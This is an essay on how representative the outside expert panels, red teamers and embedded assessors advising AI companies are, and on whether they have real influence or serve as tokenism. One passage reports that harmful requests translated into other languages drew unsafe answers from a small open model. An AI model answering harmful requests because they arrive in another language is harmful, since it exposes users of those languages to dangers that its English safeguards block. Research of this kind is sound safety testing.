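# Geographic and cultural representativeness of the expert panels that advise AI developers

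## Advisory panels and how to measure whether they are representative

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, regularly ask outsiders for advice. A psychiatrist may comment on how a chatbot should answer someone in distress, and a biologist may check whether it gives dangerous help with laboratory work. An external advisory panel is a group of such people, outside a company's staff and board, whom the company consults on its models or its model policy (its rules on how the models behave and when it releases them). These advisers are few compared with the people who use the models. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT in February 2026. This gap is why there is interest in representativeness, which is how closely a panel's make-up matches that of a stated population.

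A panel that mirrors the world's population could still have less influence than a narrow one, so composition and influence need separate measures.

### The forms that outside advice takes

A standing council is a fixed group that meets repeatedly. OpenAI created one in October 2025 to advise on mental health and healthy use of its products. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company assembled the members itself, presented its current work to them in person and planned regular check-ins. OpenAI promised to share what came of the meetings but announced no procedure for publishing the advice. It also kept control of decisions, stating, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

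Earlier that year OpenAI had consulted many of the same people informally, for instance on how to word a notice to parents whose teenager may be in distress. In a one-off consultation like this, the company chooses the adviser and the question, and shares what the adviser needs to answer it. The public usually learns of the advice from the company, if at all.

Clinician networks are larger pools of practitioners that a company consults as needed. Mental health specialists in OpenAI's Global Physician Network help shape its policies and test how ChatGPT responds in realistic situations, so they see the model's answers as well as the company's proposals. Their advice, too, mostly reaches the public through OpenAI's announcements.

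Red teaming means structured attempts to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that developers can fix the faults. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers and gave them successive versions of the model between early March and late June 2024. Red teamers see the unreleased model but may not see the discussions about releasing it. OpenAI summarises their findings in a system card, the document it publishes about a model's testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming from expert probing, in which specialists try tasks from their own field and score the model's help, and from methodology review, in which outsiders criticise the company's tests without rerunning them. Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

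In autumn 2026 companies began to let assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described assessors with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe a model during training and talk to staff. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what assessors may see or how they should report. A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and will publish its results. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

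OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the individual staff, rules on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. The agreement forbids publishing results on models that OpenAI has not released. Transluce controls the rest of its report, may say publicly what OpenAI refused, and sends an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar right to explain the limits of its work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the access fell well short of the "employee-like"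 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI answered that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Some boards go further than any of these and make binding decisions. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews disputed social media posts and publishes rulings with reasons. Meta chose the first co-chairs and then selected further members together with them. It has committed to following each ruling for the post in question, but the board's wider policy recommendations are advisory.

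### What a list of affiliations measures

Companies that announce a panel typically give each member's name, job title and employer. OpenAI did this for its well-being council and did not state nationalities. Readers then tend to assume that members come from where their employers are based.

How representative a panel appears depends on which attribute of its members is counted. A panel might include a Nigerian child psychiatrist who grew up in Lagos, speaks Yoruba and works at a hospital in Boston, and an American who has lived in Nairobi for twenty years and works remotely for a nonprofit in California. A count by employer would classify both as American. A count by nationality would give one Nigerian and one American, and a count by residence would give one person in the United States and one in Kenya. Only a count by language would show that the psychiatrist speaks Yoruba, which may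 be the most useful fact about them if the task is to judge a model's answers in that language.

People who work on AI policy across borders are often affiliated with institutions outside their region of origin. *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025) quotes one Ethiopian interviewee who works in Europe and another who works in North America. Sorting them by affiliation would place neither in Africa. One attribute is also not a reliable proxy for another. OpenAI described the GPT-4o red teamers as speaking 45 languages and having "geographic backgrounds" in 29 countries, a phrase that could refer to birth, citizenship or residence.

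Culture is the hardest of the five to count because a member's country is a poor guide to it. A country can contain many cultures, migrants bring theirs with them, and a professor in Delhi may have more in common with a professor in Toronto than with a farmer in Bihar. The only practical way to learn members' cultures is to ask them, and the answers should then be published with their consent.

### Resembling a group and acting for it

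If a panel matched the world's population on all these attributes, whether it represented the world would still depend on what "represent" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out four senses of the word that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished in 1967. One, formalistic representation, concerns how representatives obtain their position and who can hold them to account. Another, symbolic representation, concerns what representatives stand for in the eyes of the people they represent, and is judged by whether those people accept them.

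The other two senses matter most for advisory panels. In descriptive representation, the representative resembles the represented or shares their interests or experiences, and the test is how accurate the likeness is. In substantive representation, the representative acts for people, and the test is whether the policies the representative advances serve their interests. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019) notes that German has a separate verb for each idea, *darstellen* (to portray) and *vertreten* (to act for). English uses one word for both, which makes it easy to assume that a panel with a Brazilian member looks after Brazilian users. But a Brazilian heart surgeon may know much less about how a chatbot should talk to people in debt than a Canadian who has run a debt helpline in São Paulo for a decade.

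Formal representation is weak on any advisory panel because users do not elect the members and cannot dismiss them. This does not rule out representation, since charities and campaign groups also speak for people who never voted for them. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge has described a "selection model" in which people choose a representative who already shares their aims, then rely on the representative to explain his or her actions instead of threatening removal. Advisory panels differ from this model because the company chooses the members, rather than the people they represent.

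### The parity ratio

Descriptive representation at least lends itself to arithmetic. The parity ratio for a region is

parity ratio = (region's share of the panel) ÷ (region's share of the comparison population)

A value of 1 means the region has seats in proportion to its population. A value above 1 means it has more than its share, and a value below 1 means it has less.

In a hypothetical panel of ten, seven members work in the United States. The country has about 4.2% of the world's population, so the ratio of its panel share to its population share is 0.70 ÷ 0.042, or about 17. If the same panel advises on a product whose users are 15% American, the ratio of panel share to user share is 0.70 ÷ 0.15, or about 4.7. The table adds a product that sells mainly in the United States and a second panel with only two American seats.

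| Comparison population | US share | Ratio with 7 of 10 seats | Ratio with 2 of 10 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world's people | 4.2% | 16.7 | 4.8 |
| Users of a global product | 15% | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Users of a mainly American product | 70% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Depending on the row used for comparison, the panel with seven Americans has either far too many Americans or exactly the proportional number. The panel with two Americans has too many by the first row and too few by the last. A claim that a panel is "unrepresentative" is therefore incomplete without a specified population.

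The population a panel should represent depends on the decision it is advising on. For rules about how a chatbot speaks to its users, the users are a natural choice. For a decision to release a model that could help someone make a weapon, people who have never used the product have as much at stake as those who have. A user base also reflects the company's earlier choices. If the company never launched in a country or never supported its main language, that country will have few users and therefore little claim to a seat on a panel meant to represent users.

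The ratio is hard to compare across regions because its maximum is 1 divided by the region's share of the population. Measured against the world population, the United States could reach 24, while a region with 60% of humanity could never exceed 1.7, so a large ratio for a small country and a modest one for a large region may describe equally extreme panels. The ratio also moves in large steps when panels are small. On a panel of ten, one American member gives a ratio of 2.4 against the world and none gives 0, so the panel cannot reach parity for the United States. The example above also divides a share of employers by a share of residents, which are different things, as the psychiatrist from Lagos shows. Comparisons over time are safer, because if a panel of fixed size goes from six American members to three, the ratio halves whichever population one uses.

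### The dispute over "global South"

Calculating regional ratios requires defining the regions, and the most popular grouping in discussions of AI, the "Global South", is contested. The term traditionally covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and the Middle East (excluding Israel, Japan and South Korea), and Oceania (excluding Australia and New Zealand). Some scholars instead use it for marginalised communities anywhere, including immigrants under surveillance in the United States.

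Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners in AI ethics and policy about the term "Global South" and identified four complaints. The first is that the term lumps together countries with very different cultures and political systems. A South African interviewee objected to sharing the label with China, saying that "their Global South and our Global South [are] not the same". The second is that it serves as shorthand for being behind, with European data protection law as the standard for everyone else. The third is that it suggests people in these countries do not understand technology, although American and European companies depend on those countries' minerals, labour and knowledge. The fourth is that it casts the countries as a market for products from elsewhere.

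Many interviewees still use the term because funders and publishers in rich countries recognise it. The Ethiopian researcher in Europe reported having a much better chance of getting Western attention when using it. Radiya-Dixit and Christin accept that the label can help marginalised groups win money and visibility together. They doubt that "Majority World", which some prefer, would avoid the same stereotypes for long, and they recommend naming particular countries and communities. Twenty interviews, mostly with people in universities and nonprofits, cannot show how widespread these views are, but the first complaint follows from the definition itself. Under the traditional boundaries, a panel with members from Singapore, Doha and Shanghai has as many global South members as one with members from Dhaka, Kinshasa and La Paz. An analyst who counts members by country can combine the counts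 later, but cannot recover them from a single total for the global South.

### Arnstein's ladder and the evidence for influence

None of these counts measures what members can do once they are on a panel. For that, writers on participation often use a scale by Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US housing department. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens over the result, with examples from federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein called rungs 1 and 2 non-participation, rungs 3 to 5 tokenism and rungs 6 to 8 citizen power.

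| Rung | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat people on rubber-stamp committees to win their support | Urban renewal committees where officials "educated" the citizens |
| 2. Therapy | Organisers treat powerlessness as a fault in the participants | A father complained of a hospital's fatal error with his baby; the local agency offered him child-care sessions |
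| 3. Informing | Information flows one way, often late | In Providence, a jargon-filled talk led residents to accept four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one |
| 4. Consultation | People give opinions with no assurance that anyone will heed them | In New Haven, officials asked a hostile crowd to raise hands for or against a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | People may advise, but the powerful keep the right to decide | A few hand-picked poor residents on a board that the local elite controls |
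| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | Philadelphia residents held five of eleven seats and could hold back plans until the city negotiated |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens have a majority or a veto | A New Haven neighbourhood corporation held eleven of twenty-one seats |
| 8. Citizen control | Participants run the programme | Poor black farmers formed the elected board of an Alabama marketing cooperative |

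A panel that may advise while the company decides reaches at most the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder, which is why such panels are accused of tokenism. The ladder fits these panels imperfectly, because Arnstein wrote about poor residents dealing with city hall, and a professor who advises a technology company is not in that position. Arnstein also warned that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. In many of the programmes Arnstein discussed, the residents who took part were from the upwardly mobile working class, and their consent was a poor guide to the views of the unemployed or the very poor.

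The ladder ranks formal power, but people with little formal power can still influence a decision. In one of Arnstein's own cases, residents changed a plan through consultation, which is only the fourth rung. Planners in Denver had assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents replied that the shops gave credit and were often the only place to cash a welfare cheque, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

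Influence, then, is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the panel's advice. Evidence for it comes at four levels, each harder to obtain than the one before:

1. The company sought advice.
2. Someone recorded what the advice was.
3. The decision moved in the direction advised.
4. The decision moved because of the advice.

An announcement with a list of names establishes only the first level. The second is difficult for outsiders to establish because of confidentiality terms. For example, the sample contract clauses that OpenAI has published class an assessor's own work as confidential information. OpenAI provided a better record for gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download and modify. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve, and asked outside assessors to criticise the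 method. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is evidence at the third level. OpenAI also stated that the feedback led to the changes, which is a claim to have reached the fourth.

To confirm such a claim, an outsider would need to know what the company would have done without the panel. A draft dated before the consultation would help, as would a comparison with similar decisions made without a panel. OpenAI has said that feedback from its experts shaped the tone of its messages to families about teenagers in distress. That may well be true, but without the earlier wording, outsiders can't tell whether the experts rewrote the messages or approved them as written.

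## The case for drawing advisers from more countries and cultures

People who want AI companies to draw advisers from more countries give two reasons. The first is that some harms are visible only to people who know the language, law or customs of a place, so a wider panel should catch more of them. The second is legitimacy. They argue that people who live with a system's effects have a right to a say in its rules, even if wider panels make no better decisions.

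### Harms that outsiders miss

Researchers led by Google DeepMind asked students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India to make image generators fail and to explain what was wrong with the pictures. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes many faults that would be easy to miss from California. The Ewe are a West African people, but when a participant asked for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery, the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. Participants objected to a picture of pet peacocks in India because Indian law protects the birds. In Ghana they flagged a picture of Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which breaks a taboo, and some Nigerians flagged an image of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft.

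Anyone can look up the Tuesday taboo in seconds, but only if they think to ask. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the Bengaluru researcher Madhava Gaikwad (2026) argues that AI safety tests have a similar problem. Whoever writes a test decides which harms it covers, and those choices reflect the writer's background. A test built from a list of harms rarely reveals one that is missing from the list. Automation does not help, because a program that searches the list more thoroughly still cannot notice what is missing. Gaikwad concludes that finding the missing harms requires evaluators who live and work in other settings.

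Different authors write different lists of risks. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's 2024 strategy as naming four kinds of risk. One is environmental, which Okolo and Raji connect with the pollution that foreign mining and oil companies have caused on the continent. Another is risk to African values, including the loss of native knowledge. A continental strategy and a chatbot's safety test serve different purposes, but an American company's list would probably not have had these headings.

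Gaikwad's precedents from other fields are less clear-cut. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and traced almost all of it to faulty installation and exploited bank procedures. Outsiders later found new kinds of attack, such as working out a secret key from how long a calculation takes. Their technical background set them apart, so the case supports variety of training at least as well as variety of country. Pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, are a closer match. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients. But other researchers had documented the effect in 2005, and their findings prompted no fix in the fifteen years between.

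Gaikwad also ran a small experiment. A program translated harmful requests from a standard English test into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and Gaikwad put them to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English requests and 35 of the 375 translated ones. The experiment took about two hours on a laptop, with a second program judging the answers. A model that handles known harms safely in English can therefore fail in other languages, and a developer can discover this without foreign advisers. The argument for including such advisers depends on harms missing from the English test, which the experiment could not reveal.

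A company that releases its product and waits for complaints, instead of consulting advisers from more countries, may miss harms abroad. Gaikwad says that databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so harms elsewhere are less likely to reach them. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), adds that a complaint in the global South often goes to a regional sales office that has little to do with policy. In one of the paper's cases, Kenyan herders used an American-designed tool to spot malnourished cattle, but it repeatedly misjudged lean local breeds because its developers had trained it on heavier Western ones.

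### The odds that someone on the panel knows

Suppose a share *p* of the people a company might recruit would recognise a particular harm. A randomly chosen member misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* members of a panel miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the panel contains at least one person who would recognise it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of the pool who would recognise the harm | 8 members | 20 members | 50 members |
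|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 34% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Widening the pool does more than enlarging the panel. If 5% of the people in a company's recruitment pool would recognise the harm, a panel of eight has a 34% chance of including at least one of them. If 20% would recognise it, the chance is 83%. To get the same result from the narrower pool, the company would need about 35 members. If nobody in the pool would recognise the harm, enlarging the panel does not help.

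The formula assumes that the company picks members at random. In practice, companies choose people they have heard of, often through existing advisers, and people who know each other tend to know similar things, so the true chance is lower. But a company that already suspects a problem in Karnataka can recruit someone from there, and one seat is enough. The formula is therefore most useful for harms that nobody at the company has thought of.

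It also assumes that a lone member who recognises the harm will speak up and that the others will believe them. If a member who recognises the harm has only a 50% chance of raising it and persuading the rest, *p* is in effect halved, and the 83% falls to 57%.

Even under the generous assumptions, a panel of eight would recognise on average only about 34 of 100 separate harms if each were familiar to 5% of the pool. Rastogi and colleagues had 524 participants, and a random group of that size would have a more than 99% chance of including someone who recognises a harm familiar to only 1% of the pool. The knowledge argument therefore supports large networks of testers more strongly than a more varied council of eight, though experiments are needed to show how far testers' backgrounds change what they find.

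### A say for the people affected

*The Right to AI* (2025) draws on democratic theory to make the legitimacy argument that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people they affect. AI systems already influence who gets a loan, which political content people see and whom universities admit. The paper warns that without input from those affected, control passes to unaccountable elites.

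The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, applied the same idea to countries in Geneva in July 2026. He described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" and said that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, similarly complained in November that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres noted there that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

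Some writers combine the two arguments. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) starts from a technical fault. Safety filters designed in English fail when people mix languages, as many Hindi and Arabic speakers do. Because the resulting harms fall mostly on people who are already marginalised, the paper also treats multilingual safety as an issue of fairness and participation.

A distinction by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas helps to separate the knowledge argument from the legitimacy argument. One can justify a rule by reasoning alone, or one can put the reasons to the people affected and let them object. Habermas favoured the second, with the real people taking part. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a recent proposal for a "soft" version of it, in which an AI system predicts what those people would say. Current models simulate people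 poorly. If a company could one day simulate an adviser from Dhaka perfectly, the knowledge argument for including the adviser would no longer apply, but the legitimacy argument still would, because nobody in Dhaka would have had a chance to object.

"Legitimacy" has a second meaning, which surveys can measure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines it as recognition, a judgment by the people subject to power that someone is exercising it rightfully. By this standard, a system that works well can still fail if people cannot see who wrote the rules or whom to ask for a change. A company could have one kind of legitimacy without the other. It could win acceptance in Indonesia by appointing a popular Indonesian whose advice it ignores, or it could take excellent advice from an Indonesian whom no one there has heard of.

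Neither meaning leads directly to seats on a company's panel. Guterres and Mottley were asking for a role for governments, and inviting a professor in Bridgetown would not give the government of Barbados that role. The people affected include many who are not users. Anthony and colleagues describe contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review violent and sexual material for AI companies, often with little or no counselling. If people should have a say because they are affected, these workers have a stronger claim than most of the experts a company would consider inviting.

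### Mistrust and rival coalitions

Other supporters of wider consultation appeal to the self-interest of those who now decide. Sumaya Nur Adan did so in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, published on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, shortly before Britain's 2023 AI summit. Adan conceded that small groups agree faster and that a few countries host nearly all the leading developers, but argued that AI capabilities spread, and that one country that fails to control, say, software for designing biological weapons could endanger everyone. Other countries' cooperation will therefore matter, and they are more likely to cooperate if they took part in the early talks. Countries left out may distrust the whole project or join a rival one, and Adan pointed to China's efforts to win over developing countries.

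Adan cites two failed treaties as evidence of mistrust: the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Rich countries led the negotiations on both, but they are weak examples because the decisive opposition also came from within the rich world. France left the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

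The prediction about rivals has held up better. China and 28 other countries founded an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more soon joined and that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CGTN, presented the organization as an answer to the calls of the global South. It is harder to say whether exclusion drove countries to join. Russia and Belarus had plenty of other reasons to side with China, and Brazil signed even though it already belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, one of the mainly Western forums that Adan discussed.

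Writing for Carnegie, Anthony and colleagues support the argument about trust with a 2021 poll in which people in lower-income countries distrusted AI the most. They attribute this distrust to governance that leaves out those people's perspectives, but poorer countries differ from richer ones in many other ways that could explain the result. The cattle case shows a more direct link, since the herders stopped trusting the tool after it gave wrong answers. But better testing might have prevented those errors even with no Kenyan on any panel.

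Most of these arguments concern treaties, and only some apply to companies. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest reason for wider involvement may be effectiveness, because bad actors can move to whichever country stays outside an agreement. That reason is weak for an advisory panel, because OpenAI's rules apply to its models in Ghana whether or not a Ghanaian advised on them. But a company needs customers, and governments can set conditions. Mottley wants the power to cut off a purchased model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". A company that has consulted people in a country may find such negotiations easier, though nobody has yet tested this.

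Supporters of inclusion also disagree about where it should happen. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tracks for international summits. A core group with advanced AI industries or relevant regulation would handle the risks of the most capable systems, and a wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. The 16 possible core members it lists include China, India and the United Arab Emirates but none from Africa or Latin America. If the knowledge argument is right, this would put many of the people best placed to notice an overlooked harm in the track that mostly discusses benefits. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, one of the memo's many co-authors, and other colleagues argue that taking part does not by itself confer authority.

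### Whether one member can speak for a country

A single Nigerian adviser cannot speak for more than 200 million Nigerians. This objection seriously weakens the legitimacy argument, because Nigerians have no vote on who advises the company. It weakens the knowledge argument much less, because that argument requires only one person who notices that something is wrong. But one adviser is not enough when a company wants to know how common a reaction is. An adviser can report that some people find an image of a cat's eye sinister, but the company would need a survey to find out whether 2% or 60% do. The UN's scientific panel on AI avoids the objection by not claiming to represent anyone. Guterres said its forty members come from every region but serve in a personal capacity.

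Advisers also tend to come from national elites, who may have little in common with the people a system harms. This weakens both arguments. If a professor in Nairobi knows no more about Boran cattle than a professor in Ohio, recruiting more Kenyan professors does not change *p*. The professor may also have different interests from the herders, and so be a poor choice to defend theirs. Rastogi and colleagues tried to reach a wider range of people by working in smaller cities such as Phagwara and Cape Coast, but they still recruited university students, who were younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours.

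Replacing the professors with herders would not fully solve the problem. Interviews showed that the Kenyan herders did not know the developers had trained the tool on foreign breeds. Working out what had gone wrong required knowledge of both the cattle and the training data, and a well-connected local expert may be able to combine the two. A panel balanced by country can also overlook marginalised groups within Europe and North America. Anthony and colleagues point out that many of the harms they describe also fall on these groups.

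People within a culture also disagree. One participant in Karnataka, in southern India, complained that a request for an Indian bride produced only North Indian weddings. Another participant flagged a picture of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. An adviser who knows India can settle the first complaint because it is about a fact. The second is a judgment that many Indians would reject, and some would welcome the picture as a sign of tolerance.

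For judgments like that one, the knowledge argument supports only the claim that a local adviser can warn a company that some people will take offence. Rastogi and colleagues leave open what the company should do about it. The legitimacy argument faces a bigger problem, because the person who fills a seat for "Indian culture" may in practice represent one side of an Indian dispute. If the company blocked the picture on that member's advice, it would be restricting what Hyderabad's Christians can depict without having given them a say.

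## The case that membership without authority is tokenism

The arguments for a wider panel depend on its members being able to affect what the company does. Several researchers doubt this. They say a company can seat advisers from every continent and still act as it would have without them. The panel may even do harm by making the company's decisions look better founded than they are.

### How a panel can lend legitimacy

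Suppose a company is about to launch a companion chatbot for lonely people. It asks twelve psychologists from twelve countries how the chatbot should word its warnings, and promises to listen to their advice but not to follow it. The company chose the psychologists, so it could leave out anyone who has campaigned against such products. Nobody discusses whether to launch, because the company also chose the question. It controls what the psychologists see, and they may never learn that some users in its trials stopped meeting their friends. When the launch announcement lists the psychologists' names and countries, readers assume that experts from around the world approved the launch.

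A company acting in good faith has ordinary reasons to pick advisers it trusts, ask them narrow questions and protect unreleased work. But together, these practices leave the advisers with only as much influence as the company chooses to give them.

Political scientists have tested something close to the claim that readers will credit the decision to the panel. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2018), in *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, asked a representative sample of Americans to read an invented news story about an eight-member state legislative committee, either all male or half female, that raised or lowered the penalties for sexual harassment. Respondents rated the process as fairer when women were present, whatever the committee decided. When it lowered the penalties, women's presence also made the decision itself seem more legitimate, especially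 to men. The same team's *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy* (2025) surveyed more than 17,000 people in 12 democracies and again found that they preferred gender-balanced councils to all-male ones.

Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo present their results as a case for including women. Critics of advisory panels could also cite them, because people were readier to accept a decision that hurt women when women were among those who made it. The analogy is loose, since the experiments varied the gender of legislators with votes and can't show how readers respond to the nationality of advisers who have no vote. Researchers could test that with the same design, using an AI company's announcement with two versions of its panel.

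### From "participation-washing" to "security theater"

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the language of participation to cover an exploitative relationship. They distinguish participation as work (for example, labelling images), as consultation, and as justice, by which they mean a long-term partnership of mutual benefit. An advisory panel is a form of consultation. The paper cites a precedent from city planning, where some authorities began to require workshops with residents before issuing a permit. Property developers held the workshops, but some ignored what the residents said.

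Sloane and colleagues object mainly on economic grounds. Machine learning is profitable partly because a company can sell the same system in a new place at little extra cost. Consultation does not scale this way because what a company learns in one place may not hold in the next. Companies therefore tend to consult early and then expand into places where they have consulted nobody. If Sloane and colleagues are right, a few more panel seats at headquarters will help little unless the company keeps paying for consultation as it grows.

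*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) is more supportive of participation and argues that AI developers should use more of it. Six of its seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind. The paper warns that participation can be co-opted, citing British rule in Africa in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and so made colonial rules appear to have local consent. It also observes that companies usually invite people to improve a product, which leaves no room to ask whether it should exist.

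In one of their cases, from 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, arguing that outsiders' tools would shape the language's future. Holding recordings the companies wanted gave them bargaining power that advisers who can offer only opinions don't have.

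*At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) focuses more on international governance than on companies. It describes a "paradox of participation", in which a body can include people in the right proportions without changing who sets its agenda and spends its money. The paper proposes that people from the global South challenge institutions that exclude them, interpret harms using local knowledge, and build alternative institutions. Only the second of these roles fits easily within a company's panel. Png's example of the first is a lawsuit by the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission against the Kenyan government's digital identity scheme. Png also lists subjects that mainstream discussions neglect, such as who owns the data centres and how companies obtain their minerals, which a panel consulted about a chatbot's tone would not get to discuss.

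*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) brought into the debate the phrase "security theater", which describes measures that reassure people without protecting them. The paper examined six red-teaming exercises from 2023 or earlier, including those for GPT-4 and Anthropic's first two Claude models. Every exercise found risky behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold its model. Developers often published too little for outsiders to tell whether they had fixed the faults. Internal teams may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and external teams usually have no power to do so.

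Taken alone, the six releases are weak evidence of theatre, because a developer can reasonably release a model after fixing a fault, and some of the models were already public. Feffer and colleagues also credit red teaming with finding faults that more systematic methods missed. They use "security theater" to describe the habit of offering red teaming as an answer to every risk.

If OpenAI published everything its advisers told it and what it did in response, it would meet much of what Feffer and colleagues ask for. But Png would still object that OpenAI had chosen the subject.

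### Evidence from practitioners

The early critiques rest mostly on history and case studies, but Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) collected figures for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommend involving outsiders to rebalance power over decisions. They then surveyed 130 people who build AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

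| Survey question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Involved outsiders to understand their needs | 58% |
| Involved outsiders to give agency to people the system affects | 11% |
| Said their system affects the general public | 28% |
| Involved the general public | 4% |
| Said their system affects people who do not use it | 32% |
| Involved such people | 11% |

The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which happen after management has decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with its users or other people it affects. These findings support the critics' points about timing and agenda. But the team recruited most respondents through a paid survey site, and the respondents worked on all kinds of AI systems, so the percentages may not hold for OpenAI or Anthropic.

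*FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, concludes that "pseudo-participation" can leave existing authority in place or even legitimise it. *Participatory AI* (2025) holds that communities may also need tools to resist a system from outside when the imbalance of power is severe.

### Signs that an outsider can check

"Real power" is too vague to look for. Birhane and colleagues offer 17 questions for organisers, including when participants join, whether they can disagree and whether they can ask if the product should exist. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) describes a tool for asking development teams similar questions. Organisers may judge themselves too generously when they answer such questions, so the table lists six signs that someone outside the company could check.

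| Sign | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The company treats advice as work | Whether anyone uses the advice, and whether the fee discourages criticism |
| Control of the agenda | Members can raise subjects the company would rather avoid | Whether the company acts on what they say |
| Access before launch | Advice arrives while the product can still change | Whether members saw everything relevant, and whether the main decisions were already final |
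| A published response to advice | The company has answered each recommendation in public | Whether its stated reasons are the real ones |
| The right to dissent publicly | Outsiders can learn of a disagreement | Whether silence means agreement or caution |
| Fixed terms | The company cannot drop a critic midway | Whether it will reappoint critics or abolish the panel |

Pay affects who can serve. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI companies often reward outside experts with prestige, free use of their models or job opportunities instead of money. A salaried professor can accept that more easily than a nurse in Dhaka who would lose a day's wages. A flat fee announced in advance would pay the nurse without rewarding agreeable advice.

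*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes the most demanding design for the published response, a "participation ledger". Each contribution gets a permanent identifier and a link to the change it led to. If an adviser reports that a chatbot misreads a Yoruba greeting, the developer turns the complaint into a test, runs it before and after the fix, and repeats it on every later version. An outsider could then see whether the fault had returned. Mushkani based the design on documents from four urban projects and has not yet tried it in a working system. Even a perfect ledger would not show whether the developer would have found the fault without the adviser.

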